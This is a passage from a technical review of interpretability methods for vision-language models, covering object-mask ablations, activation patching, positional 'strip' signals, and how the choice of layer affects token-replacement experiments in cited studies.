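Blurring alone can improve localisation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applied a Gaussian filter to gradient-based maps, which made them less noisy and better at locating objects. A map's resolution also affects its pointing-game score. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) averaged the maps of many methods over the same 16 × 16-pixel cells, the leading methods' scores moved closer together. It also describes a common scoring rule that favours coarse maps because it counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies on the object. In the cup example, the 3 × 3 box gives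 13 patches the top score, and nine of them are on the cup. The map scores a hit under this rule, but a pixel drawn at random from those 13 patches would land on the cup only 69% of the time.

A direct test would be to blur the single-token map with a 3 × 3 average and compare its score with that of the map from joint replacement. If the two scored equally well, smoothing would explain the gain. The experimenter should blur effects on the logit rather than the probability, because effects on the probability can be far from additive even when the tokens don't interact before the output. For example, suppose a blank image gives all 1,000 classes the same logit, and each of nine tokens adds 1 to the logit of the right class. One token then raises the probability of that class from 0.1% to 0.27%, but all nine together raise it to 89%.

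Under the cup's strict rule, each token scores 0 on its own, and blurring a map of zeros leaves zeros. A clear advantage for joint replacement over the blurred map would therefore be evidence that the model combines neighbouring tokens. Izadi and colleagues compare the four patch sets but not a blurred map, so the size of this effect is unknown. Smoothing cannot easily explain CAAP's lead over pixel pasting on three models, because both methods use the same box and so have the same overlap between neighbours. It could still explain part of CAAP's lead over methods with unsmoothed maps, which would need the same blur for a fair comparison.

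### From an outline to a token set

If the question concerns one object, the experimenter can replace all its tokens together. To choose these tokens from the object's outline, several studies of vision-language models use the any-overlap rule, which includes every token whose patch contains at least one pixel of the object.

Selecting every patch that the object touches usually selects some background too. A cup that fills a 42 × 42 pixel square has the area of nine 14-pixel patches, but if it is out of line with the grid both horizontally and vertically, it touches 4 × 4 = 16 patches. Only the middle four lie entirely on the cup.

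An experimenter can then shrink or grow the set to test how far the information extends. Shrinking by one token removes the outermost layer, and growing by one adds the layer of tokens around the set. If the effect of replacing the set stops increasing at some size, the tokens beyond that size add little. For the 42-pixel cup, shrinking by one leaves the four middle tokens, which cover 4/9 of the cup's area, so more than half of the cup remains visible in tokens that the experimenter doesn't replace.

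*Find the Fungible* (2026), which studies tokens of varying size, selects a token only if at least half of its area is inside the object's box. *When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?* (2026) averages the image features inside each object's mask into one token, adds a code for the object's position and size, and gives the language model only these object tokens. Each object then has one token, whatever its size, so removing an object means deleting one token. But the language model no longer receives its usual input, so the results may not carry over to a model that receives patch tokens.

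### Removing an object from the language model's input

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment with object masks in vision-language models. They used LLaVA 1.5, whose language model receives 576 projected image tokens. They replaced chosen tokens with one fixed vector, the average of all image tokens over 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and checked whether the model could still identify the object.

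They used photographs with a single small object of the category, covering about 2 to 4% of the image. To exclude photographs where the model could guess the object from the scene, they kept only those where it named the object in the original but not when noise covered the object.

The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong. The model either described the image, answered yes or no to a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?", or answered an open question such as "What is on the bed?"

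| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and 1 layer around it | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and 2 layers around it | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| High-norm tokens | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

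Neo and colleagues call the high-norm tokens "register tokens", but these are not the learned extra tokens described earlier. Replacing the high-norm tokens had almost no effect. The gradient baseline uses the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranks as most important for the answer.

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy drops by over 70% without the object's tokens. That figure is consistent with the result of replacing the object's tokens and one layer of tokens around them. Replacing only the object's tokens made a third of the descriptions wrong, as did replacing the 20 tokens with the highest gradient scores. The extra layer more than doubled the effect, so the tokens just outside the object also contain evidence for it, or at least enough to make up for the loss of the object's own tokens.

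A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same jump, from 47.5% to 82.9% for descriptions. This supports the LLaVA 1.5 result, which may be based on few images. The LLaVA 1.5 percentages in the description and yes/no columns are all whole multiples of 1/39, or of 1/41 in the random rows, although the filtered dataset contains 4,318 photographs.

### Shrinking and growing the object

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, extended the design by both shrinking and growing the any-overlap set by one and two tokens. They replaced the selected tokens with the ImageNet average. They tested two sizes of LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5, and each model had to list the objects in the image (classification) and give the coordinates of a box around one of them (localisation).

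The test set contained 2,248 objects that all three models recognised and that none reported after an inpainting model had removed the object from the photograph. The results therefore exclude cases in which the background alone was enough for an answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for LLaVA 7B and InternVL.

| Tokens replaced | Share of tokens (LLaVA) | LLaVA: localisation | LLaVA: classification | InternVL: localisation | InternVL: classification |
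|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Object shrunk by 2 | 1 | 34.7 | 57.8 | 72.7 | 83.4 |
| Object shrunk by 1 | 3 | 31.7 | 55.3 | 72.4 | 81.9 |
| Object | 8 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Object grown by 1 | 14 | 0.7 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| Object grown by 2 | 21 | 0.3 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 20.7 |
| High-norm tokens | 1 | 35.1 | 59.5 | 72.6 | 83.4 |
| Highest gradient scores | 8 | 15.8 | 44.0 | 16.2 | 71.0 |
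| Random | 8 | 35.1 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 83.0 |

For InternVL, the gradient and random rows use 16% of the tokens, the nearest published size above the object's share.

Replacing the object's tokens did far more damage than replacing the same number of random tokens. The effect rose sharply between the shrunken set and the full one, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries. The small effect of the shrunken sets could mean that the outermost tokens carry the evidence, but it could equally mean that the middle and the edge both carry it and either is enough.

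In LLaVA 7B, replacing the middle of the object lowered localisation accuracy by 3.6 points, and replacing the whole object lowered it by 29.4. Replacing only the outermost patches would help to explain the difference. If that lowered accuracy by about 26 points, the two effects would add up to the full drop and the evidence would lie mainly at the edge. If replacing the edge alone also had little effect, the evidence in the middle and at the edge would be redundant.

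Small objects also weaken the test. A set two tokens wide disappears when shrunk by one token on each side, and a set four tokens wide when shrunk by two. The intervention then changes nothing in those images, so including them in the average moves the accuracy for the shrunken sets towards that of the unmodified model.

The supplement to *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* repeats the comparison on 1,957 objects from a second dataset, Pascal VOC. LLaVA 7B's localisation accuracy fell from 52.4% to 9.5% without the object's tokens, and to 50.4% without the same number of random tokens. InternVL's localisation accuracy was about the same without the tokens with the highest gradient scores (27.0%) as without the object's own tokens (26.4%), but its classification accuracy was much higher without the former (89.3%) than without the latter (52.9%).

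#### Tokens added to an object or shuffled within it

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also enlarged objects without changing the photograph. They copied randomly chosen tokens from the object into the one or two layers of background tokens around it. The models' predicted boxes grew accordingly, best matching the true box enlarged by one token when one layer was added and by two tokens when two were added.

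They then shuffled the tokens within the object, which is the shuffled map from the earlier list of controls applied to a single image. LLaVA 7B's localisation accuracy stayed at 35.3%, but InternVL's fell from 72.6% to 37.7%, although the paper describes the drop as slight in general. Classification hardly changed in any model. So the order of an object's tokens at this point in the model matters little for naming the object, but in InternVL it matters for locating the object, and a correspondence map that pairs the tokens wrongly could distort the result.

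#### An object that appears twice

InternVL receives each photograph as a small overview and a set of enlarged tiles, so an object covers tokens in both. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens, classification accuracy fell by 9.5 points if they replaced only those in the overview, by 6.6 points if they replaced only those in the tiles, and by 50.1 points if they replaced both.

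They describe this as synergy rather than redundancy. The interaction defined in the previous section is 50.1 − 9.5 − 6.6 = +34.0. In a test that removes evidence, this positive value indicates redundancy, because either view can largely substitute for the other. Under either name, an object's patch set must include its tokens in every view, or the experimenter will underestimate the object's importance.

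### Naming a relation without the object

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, applied the same mask rule to questions about two objects. They used 614 photographs in which one object is left of, right of, in front of or behind another. The model had to give a box for each object and choose the relation from four options. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens of either the target, whose position the question asks about, or the reference object, again with the ImageNet average. For each set, they also replaced an equal number of random tokens. They did not test high-norm tokens.

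Of their three models, only Qwen2.5-VL answered the question about relations well, choosing the right relation in 96.1% of cases. LLaVA 13B reached 40.2%. LLaVA 7B reached 24.8%, which is chance level with four options, so its accuracy could not drop. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL in per cent.

| Tokens replaced | Share of tokens | Target box | Reference box | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
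| None | 0 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target shrunk by 1 | 2.2 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 95.9 |
| Target | 4.2 | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Target grown by 1 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Random | 4.2 | 84.4 | 86.5 | 95.4 |
| Random | 6.7 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| Reference | 6.5 | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Reference grown by 1 | 10.2 | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
| Random | 10.2 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 95.1 |

Without the target's tokens, the model could rarely draw a box around the target but still named the relation almost as often as before. Liu and colleagues conclude that spatial reasoning requires the objects' rough locations but not their exact boundaries.

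Another possible explanation is that the replaced tokens reveal where the object was. They all have the same average vector, so they form a uniform area with the outline of the missing object. A model might infer from that area alone that something is on the left. To test this, the experimenter could replace a second area of the same shape on the opposite side of the reference object. If the model relied on the uniform area, its answers should become less reliable.

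The second is redundancy between the objects. In a photograph with only two objects, the position of one often reveals their spatial relation, because an object near the right edge probably has the other one to its left. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens of one object at a time. Replacing both objects' tokens together would show whether the model needs at least one of the two sets.

Blocking all attention to the object tokens, in every layer, reduced accuracy on relations much more. This supports the view that the model uses information from the objects' positions, though later layers could also have read the uniform area through that attention.

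### Controls of equal size and shape

The results for random tokens support the earlier advice to give a control as many tokens as the main experiment. In LLaVA 7B, Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that replacing 8% of the tokens at random lowered localisation accuracy by 0.2 points and replacing 48% lowered it by 9.7. Equal size also matters when comparing a grown set with the original. In the same model, growing the set by one layer lowered classification accuracy from 19.4% to 11.3%. The number of tokens does not explain that drop, because going from 8% to 16% random tokens changed classification accuracy by only 0.2 points.

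A random control of equal size is not enough, because its tokens are scattered. In a 4 × 4 block, each token has on average 5.25 of its eight possible neighbours in the block. Among 16 tokens drawn at random from LLaVA's 576, each has on average only about 0.2 neighbours in the set. Removing a scattered token therefore usually leaves its neighbours intact, and they may carry the same evidence, whereas removing a block also removes most of each token's neighbours. The random controls in all three studies probably underestimate the damage from removing any connected area of the same size.

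A better control is to move the object's mask elsewhere in the same image, keeping its size and shape and avoiding any overlap with the object. The moved mask should preferably cover another object, because replacing a patch of sky may have little effect for unrelated reasons. *Find the Fungible* does part of this. It blocks attention to the tokens of the object in the question, then to an equal number of tokens on another object, and compares how much each intervention lowers the probability of the correct answer. It leaves out tokens that qualify for both objects. The two sets of tokens may still differ in arrangement.

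The gradient baseline tests whether another set of tokens of the same size could do as much damage as the object mask. On Pascal VOC, one did for localisation in InternVL, so the large effect of the object mask did not mean that the mask was the only important set.

### An average or another image

The three mask studies use mean ablation, which replaces tokens with an average vector to test whether the model needs them. This removes information about the image without adding information from another particular image. The method needs no source image or correspondence map, and the restored effect is undefined because there is no source output to compare with.

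Replacing tokens with those from another image also brings in that image's evidence, so it can test what the tokens contain. Replacing a red cup's tokens with the average may leave the model unable to name the colour, but if replacing them with a blue cup's tokens changes the answer to "blue", the tokens evidently contain the colour.

An average is not a neutral input, however. Neo and colleagues chose it partly to keep the length of the vectors normal, but the average of several vectors can't be longer than their average length,

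$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \Big\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert e_i \rVert ,$$

and it is shorter unless they all point in the same direction. A block of identical, somewhat short vectors is an input that the language model never receives from a real photograph. For CAAP, Izadi and colleagues compared black, white, noisy, blurred and mean-coloured target images and found little difference in how well the maps fitted the model's behaviour. The mask studies offer no similar comparison of replacement vectors.

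Schaumlöffel et al. and Liu et al. also ran activation patching with two images, using the original photograph as the source and a copy with the object removed by the inpainting model as the target. Copying by grid index suits these pairs, as it does Wang et al.'s edited photographs. Both teams replaced the outputs of one attention head at a time across the whole prompt and measured the restored effect on the model's error. This method identifies heads without using an object mask.

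The same pairs of images would also allow a restoration experiment, in which the experimenter copies the original object's tokens into the run on the inpainted copy, first with the shrunken mask, then with the full and grown masks. The shrunken mask had little effect in the removal experiments, which could mean either that the middle of the object lacked the evidence or that the edge duplicated it. If copying only the middle tokens brought the object back into the answer, the middle must carry enough evidence by itself.

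## Information that lies outside the object

In the mask experiments above, models had to name an object or draw a box around it, and most of the evidence lay on the object or right beside it. Questions about how objects are arranged can depend on tokens much further away. An experimenter who replaces only the object's tokens may therefore find no effect, even though the image tokens contain the answer.

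### Squares and strips

The clearest case comes from *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*. Each image shows three coloured squares, equally spaced in a row or column, and the model must name the colour of the square on one side of the middle one.

1. Take a target image with a red, a green and a blue square from left to right, and a source image in which red and blue have changed places.
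2. Copy the tokens of the source's red square, which is on the right, onto the target's red square, which is on the left. Do the same for blue.
3. In one version, copy only the tokens on the squares. In the other, copy each square together with the strip of background above and below it.
4. Ask which colour is to the left of green.

As in the mirrored replacement described earlier, each token replaces one from a patch of the same colour, so only the position information in the tokens changes. If the model uses that information, its answer should change from red to blue.

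The experimenters ran this on five vision-language models, with 100 image pairs per condition (50 for Pixtral), and kept only pairs in which the model answered correctly on both images. The number of replaced tokens depends on the model. The counts in the table include both strips over the full height of the grid.

| Model | Token grid | One square | Strip width | Tokens in two squares | Tokens in two strips |
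|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7B and 2B), Qwen3-VL | 12 × 12 | 2 × 2 | 4 | 8 (6%) | 96 (67%) |
| Gemma 3 | 16 × 16 | 3 × 3 | 3 | 18 (7%) | 96 (38%) |
| Pixtral | 15 × 15 | 2 × 2 | 2 | 8 (4%) | 60 (27%) |

In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping the squares alone did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Swapping the strips did change it, whether the experimenters replaced the projected image tokens or the language model's states in any layer up to about 24 of 28. The results for squares alone were also less stable. When the experimenters went from 50 to 100 pairs, the largest effect over all layers moved by up to 0.19 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.23 in Gemma 3, compared with 0.04 and 0.12 for strips. Swapping the squares alone is therefore better described as having no reliable effect than as having no effect.

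The paper concludes that the square tokens alone don't carry enough information about order to determine the answer. Yet linear probes trained on those tokens distinguished left, middle and right almost perfectly on new images, so the tokens do contain the order. When only the square tokens are swapped, they contain one order and the background tokens still contain the other, and the model's answer usually matches the background. The model may read order mainly from the background, or it may combine many tokens, with eight being too few to outweigh the rest. Swapping the background of the strips while leaving the squares in place would help distinguish these explanations.

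Size alone probably doesn't explain the strips' effect. If the replacement only destroyed the position information, the model's answers should be split between red and blue, but replacing the strips made it answer blue. A control of equal size would still be useful, but Qwen2-VL has no room for one because its three strips of four columns fill the whole grid. Gemma 3 has gaps of three columns between its strips, so a control could swap two of those gaps, which would replace 96 tokens of plain background.

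The strips also suggest another explanation for a result in the previous section, where Qwen2.5-VL could still name the spatial relation between two objects after Liu, Li and colleagues replaced the tokens of one of them. If background tokens in that model also contain the order of the objects, replacing one object's tokens left much of the evidence in place.

### When the strips form

The experimenters found the strips by accident when they trained a probe on square tokens only and then applied it to every token in the image. Background tokens in the same columns as a square received that square's label, such as "left". To find where this pattern arises, they trained a separate probe at each layer of two vision encoders. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to a square's label on the square itself, on the background in the same columns, and everywhere else. Chance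 is 0.33.

| Encoder layer | Gemma 3: square | Same columns | Elsewhere | Qwen2-VL: square | Same columns | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Gemma 3's tokens contain absolute position embeddings from the input onward, and tokens in the same column share part of their embedding, so the strips are present before the first attention layer. Qwen2-VL's encoder uses rotary embeddings. There, the probe starts at chance, and the strips form over the first five to ten layers as attention passes information along rows and columns.

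At layer 0 of Gemma 3, background tokens cannot contain information about the squares, because no token has yet attended to another. The probe has learned only the columns, so "left" means the left part of the image. In later layers the background may also contain information about the squares, and the earlier comparison of location with order suggests that both are present at the encoder's output. Applying the probes to an empty image would show how much of each strip depends on the squares.

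### The language model's own ordering signal

When the experimenters removed the encoder's ordering signal, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on squares fell from 100% to 60%, and Gemma 3's fell from 98% to 57%, with chance at 33%. They interpret the remaining accuracy as a sign that the language model compensates. That interpretation doesn't hold in every case, since Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on pictures of everyday objects fell from 96% to 19%, which is below chance.

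The experimenters then repeated the swap of the square tokens alone. This swap had no reliable effect in the intact model, but now it changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answer when made in layers 11 to 20 of the language model. The language model had evidently worked out the order in its middle layers and stored it on the square tokens. The patch set was the same in both conditions, and the main difference was whether the background held a competing signal.

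The paper describes the language model's signal as a backup, but it may also be active in normal operation, because vertical arrangements strengthened the ordering signal in the same middle layers even with the encoder's signal intact. The experiment also covers only the pairs that the model still answered correctly after the removal. For squares arranged diagonally, this left between 18 and 46 of the 100 pairs.

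#### Qwen3-VL and Pixtral

In Qwen3-VL, swapping strips among the projected image tokens had no effect, but swapping them from layer 1 of the language model onwards changed the answer. After the experimenters removed the encoder's signal, the language model's own signal appeared only in layers 12 to 23, which suggests that the order information in the earlier layers came from the encoder. The paper attributes the null result to Qwen3-VL passing image features into the language model at several points. Features from intermediate encoder layers also enter the early language-model layers, where they restore the original order after a replacement at the input. An experimenter who replaces activations at only one of these points can get a null result even with the right token positions.

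Swapping strips changed Pixtral's answers only in layers 8 to 17 of its language model. The effect was clear for horizontal arrangements and weak for most vertical ones. Once the experimenters had removed the encoder's signal, swapping the squares alone also had an effect in these layers. The paper concludes that Pixtral's language model constructs the order with little help from the encoder, which may explain why the model answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

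Two other results complicate this explanation. If the language model stored the order on the square tokens alone, swapping those tokens in layers 8 to 17 should have worked in the intact model too, but it did not. When the experimenters strengthened the ordering directions in Pixtral's projected image tokens, 12 of its 44 wrong answers on photographs became correct, against 1 with random directions. Pixtral's language model can therefore use an ordering signal from the image tokens, even if its encoder normally provides a weak one. Pixtral was also tested on only 50 image pairs, and on far fewer in some conditions after the removal.

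### Replacing every image token

An experimenter can avoid choosing a region by replacing all the image tokens. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* did this with pairs of pictures showing the same object in its usual colour and in an altered one. For example, the source run received a yellow banana and the target run a blue one. The experimenters replaced the tokens at a layer near the crossover, the point from which the logit for the colour in the image stays above the logit for the usual colour. They counted a flip if the answer changed from blue to yellow.

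Replacing only the last token flipped 0 to 1% of answers, while replacing every token, including text, flipped 60 to 84%. The table compares the all-token flip rates with those from replacing only the image tokens, in 100 pairs per model. The last column is the image-only rate divided by the all-token rate, calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| Model | Crossover, as a share of depth | Flips, all tokens | Flips, image tokens only | Share retained |
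|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71% | 82 | 57 | 70% |
| InternVL2 8B | 66% | 63 | 51 | 81% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68 | 67 | 99% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 57% | 84 | 84 | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 52% | 73 | 73 | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42% | 78 | 77 | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40% | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| InternVL2 26B | 37% | 72 | 72 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 82 | 83 | 101% |

The answers in the two unmodified runs set the upper limit on the all-token figure. The paper attributes some of the missing flips to redundancy between layers, but after a full replacement the later layers receive nothing from the target run. In the remaining cases, the model probably already answered "yellow" for the blue banana, or did not answer "yellow" for the yellow one. The paper treats the absence of flips from yellow to blue as evidence that the effect runs in one direction, but this absence also follows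 from the design, because no source image contained the altered colour.

The image-only figures are more useful. In seven of the nine models, replacing only the image tokens reproduced practically the whole effect. In Qwen2-VL 7B it reproduced 70%, and the paper suggests that this model has moved some of the visual information to text positions. The paper also concludes that text tokens have no causal role, since replacing them alone flipped almost no answers. These two claims are inconsistent for Qwen2-VL 7B. Replacing the image tokens flipped 57 answers, replacing the text tokens flipped none, and replacing both flipped 82. The interaction is +25, so in about a quarter of the pairs the text tokens held enough of the old colour to keep the answer from changing when only the image tokens were replaced.

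The paper attributes retention to architecture and size, since all three larger models reach 100%, but depth could also explain it. The two models with low retention also have the two latest crossovers, so the experimenters intervened later in them, when more information may have left the image tokens. Replacing image tokens in Qwen2-VL 7B at half its depth would test this.

#### Why this would be trivial in a classifier

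When a classifier averages its final patch tokens to predict the class, replacing all of its patch tokens at any layer repeats the source run from that point, so the restored effect is 1 at every layer by construction. In a classifier with a class token, that token is the only other place the information could be.

In a vision-language model, replacing all the projected image tokens at the input is trivial because it is the same as showing the model the other image. In later layers, the text tokens may already hold image content from the target run. The effect restored by replacing the image tokens at these layers shows how much the answer still depends on them, and the layer where this effect falls shows roughly when the information moved to the text tokens.

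Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used this to compare questions about what an object is, how two objects are arranged, and where an object is in the image. They replaced all the image tokens, all the text tokens or the last token, one layer at a time. Both images in a pair came with the same question, so the text positions matched. For questions about position in photographs, the source was a mirror image of the target.

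In Qwen3-VL-4B, replacing the image tokens had a large effect on object naming throughout the network, while replacing the text tokens had no effect in any layer. For spatial relations, the effect moved from the image tokens to the text tokens in the middle layers, after which replacing the image tokens changed nothing. Salazar and colleagues also made the two conflict by replacing the text tokens in every layer and leaving the image tokens unchanged. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the replaced text tokens.

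| Question | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What the object is | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| How two objects are arranged | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Where the object is | 0.0 | 89.9 |

When the prompt listed the possible answers, replacing the text tokens had a substantial effect on object naming too. An object mask applied to image tokens in a late layer may therefore have no effect on a spatial question because the model no longer takes information from those tokens.

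Salazar and colleagues also disrupted the direct route from image tokens to the last token, by blocking attention or by replacing activations with ones from corrupted inputs. The models still performed the task by getting the information through the text tokens. As with the ordering signal in *The Dual Mechanisms*, removing one source of information led the models to use another that they normally rely on less, or not at all. Swapping in activations from another valid image is less likely to cause this, because the usual route still carries a normal signal.

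### Seven categories of tokens

Between a single object mask and the whole sequence lies the option of dividing the sequence into groups and restoring one group at a time. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. They took 500 photographs, asked whether a particular object that was present was in the image, and recorded the probability of "yes". Noise over the whole image gave the corrupted run. They then restored clean activations for one category of tokens at one layer, and computed the restored effect on the probability. The seven categories are:

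1. image tokens that come before the object in the sequence, as a control;
2. image tokens on the object;
3. image tokens that come after the object;
4. text tokens near the start of the question;
5. text tokens that name the object;
6. later text tokens;
7. the last token.

For each category they separately restored attention outputs, MLP outputs and whole hidden states. Most of the results are in heat maps, which show where the object tokens had an effect more clearly than how large it was. Among MLP outputs, the object's image tokens mattered in the early layers, the words naming the object in the middle layers, and the last token in the deep ones. For hidden states, the effect came from the image tokens in roughly layers 0 to 10 and from the last token in layers 18 to 31. Restoring the last token's attention outputs had a strong effect in the middle layers, where the model collects information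 from the rest of the sequence. Object tokens thus contributed mainly in the early layers, and restoring them later recovered little.

The categories leave out some of the tokens that matter in *The Dual Mechanisms*. Image tokens enter the sequence row by row, with 24 per row in LLaVA-1.5. An object of 4 × 4 tokens therefore spans 76 consecutive positions, of which 16 lie on the object. The other 60 are background to its left and right, and by definition they come neither before nor after the object. When objects are arranged one above the other, the strips run along these same rows. The size of the control category also depends on where the object is in the photograph, since an object near the top has few image tokens before it.

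When layers are restored one at a time, the sizes of their effects don't show by themselves how many copies of the evidence a model holds. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, added noise to all the image tokens of five models and restored single attention or MLP layers, then groups of them together. On average, the joint effect was 0.32 times the sum of the single effects, ignoring their signs, which they interpret as strong redundancy. Layers that pass the same signal along a chain would also produce a low ratio. If a signal runs through three layers in turn and restoring any one of them recovers it fully, the single effects add up to three times the joint effect, so the ratio is 0.33 without any duplicate copies. Ignoring the signs lowers the ratio further if some layers have opposite effects.

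### What to do after a null result for a mask

When replacing an object's tokens has no effect, the experimenter cannot conclude that the image tokens lack information about the object. Other image tokens may hold it, text tokens may already have received it, or the model may take it in again at a later layer. A few more replacements can distinguish these cases.

1. Replace all the image tokens at the same layer. If the answer changes, image tokens outside the object matter, either alone or together with the object's own.
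2. If it doesn't change, replace the text tokens, and then the text and image tokens together. A change only in the joint replacement means that both hold the evidence, as in Qwen2-VL 7B.
3. Repeat the image replacement in earlier layers, in case the information has already moved on.
4. Check whether the encoder feeds the language model at more than one layer. If so, replace the features at every entry point.

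Enlarging the patch set makes the result less specific. If patching two squares changes the answer, the information is in 8 of 144 tokens. If patching two strips changes it, the information is somewhere in 96 tokens, some of which may not contribute. Replacing all 144 at the input shows only that the model answers differently when given a different image.

Reporting both the largest set that failed and the smallest that worked is therefore informative. In Qwen2-VL-7B these are 8 and 96 tokens. If the nearest background matters most, padding the squares by one layer at a time, as in the mask studies, would narrow this gap. If the signal is spread evenly along the columns, extending the squares up and down would be more efficient than padding all sides. Restoring random subsets of the strips, with the scoring method described earlier for cup tokens, could identify individual positions without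 assuming any shape.

### From drawn squares to photographs

Most of the evidence about strips comes from computer-generated images. *The Dual Mechanisms* repeated the experiment with coloured shapes, pictures of objects, diagonal arrangements and 15 photographic backgrounds, and in each case strips changed the answer more reliably than squares. The most realistic scenes in the swap experiments each combined two photographs, with a shared object in the middle and one object on either side. These scenes contain real objects, but the experimenters still controlled the arrangement.

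The main limit the paper reports is that a swap needs two images that differ in exactly one factor, and unmodified photographs don't provide such pairs. The causal analysis also covers only left, right, above, below and their diagonal combinations, leaving relations such as "between" to future work.

The experimenters tested a related prediction on ordinary photographs. If order is spread over all the image tokens, strengthening it everywhere should correct mistakes about left and right or above and below. They added the probes' directions to every image token and report that this corrected 40% of Gemma 3's mistakes and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions.

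These figures use the strength that worked best for each question, which the experimenters could find only by knowing the right answer. With one strength chosen on separate examples, the directions corrected 10 of 31 horizontal mistakes in Qwen2-VL-2B, against 5 for random directions. In Gemma 3 they corrected 9 of 41, against 7. Strengthening the signal also broke answers that had been correct. Over all 440 questions at a fixed strength, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9% in Qwen2-VL-2B but only from 52.7% to 53.6% in Gemma 3. These results are evidence that Qwen2-VL-2B's image tokens carry a usable ordering signal for photographs, but the evidence for Gemma 3 is much weaker. They don't show that the signal lies in strips, because the experimenters added the directions to every token at once.

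Results on drawn shapes may also fail to carry over to photographs because the model may use different tokens to answer the same question. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B answered questions about an object's location directly from the image tokens when the image contained a single drawn shape, but mostly through the text tokens when it was a photograph. An experimenter who chose the intervention layer using drawn shapes could therefore intervene too late in photographs.

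Mirrored photographs may let an experimenter test strips of patches on natural scenes. If an image's width is a whole number of patches, mirroring moves each patch exactly onto a patch position. On a grid $W$ columns wide, column $c$ of the target therefore matches column $W - 1 - c$ of the source. Within the columns that contain two objects, the experimenter could copy first only the patches on the objects and then all the patches in those columns. Lettering and objects that face one way would look different in the mirrored source, so the test would suit questions about position better than questions about appearance.

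## The layer of the replacement and the class token

After choosing a correspondence map and a patch set, an experimenter still has to pick a layer and decide whether to replace the whole residual stream there or only what one part of the layer adds to it. Replacing the same tokens can switch the output at one layer and have no effect a few layers later. Some of these results follow from the architecture alone and would be the same in an untrained model.

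### Replacing everything after one layer

Let $z_\ell$ stand for all the token vectors after layer $\ell$, including the class token and any register tokens. The remaining layers and the classifier receive no other input, so the output is a function of $z_\ell$ alone:

$$M = F_\ell(z_\ell) .$$

Overwriting every token of the target run with its counterpart from the source run gives $F_\ell(z_\ell^{\text{source}}) = M_{\text{source}}$, so the restored effect is exactly 1. This holds at every layer and for any two images that give different outputs. A sweep over layers therefore produces a flat line and cannot localize the effect to particular layers.

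The replacement is still worth running once to test the code. A result other than 1 may mean that the code skipped the class token or the register tokens, or that it stored activations at one layer and wrote them back at another. The test can't reveal mistakes in selecting a smaller patch set, because it selects every token.

*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* reports this check on three vision-language models that answered questions about damaged images. The image reaches the language model only through the encoder's tokens. In every run, replacing the output of a whole encoder block with its output for the undamaged image restored the undamaged image's answer margin exactly.

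In another experiment, they moved each token of Qwen2.5-VL-3B gradually from its damaged value to its undamaged one:

$$y(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x^{\text{target}} + \alpha\,x^{\text{source}} .$$

They did this at one of three encoder blocks or at the projection, with 200 samples and noisy images. At $\alpha = 1$ the accuracy must equal the undamaged accuracy, so reaching it doesn't show that the damage is concentrated at that block. At intermediate values, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$ without a dip, which suggests that later layers can process mixtures of the two versions of a token.

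Restoring a randomly chosen third of the patch tokens at the last encoder block recovered about half of the gap.

### Replacing what one part of a layer adds

An experimenter can instead replace the output of one layer's attention part at all positions. The state after that step is then

$$z'_\ell = a_\ell^{\text{source}} + z_{\ell-1}^{\text{target}} ,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the attention output. The skip connection still carries everything that the target run had computed up to that point. The restored effect can therefore take any value, even though the replacement covers every token.

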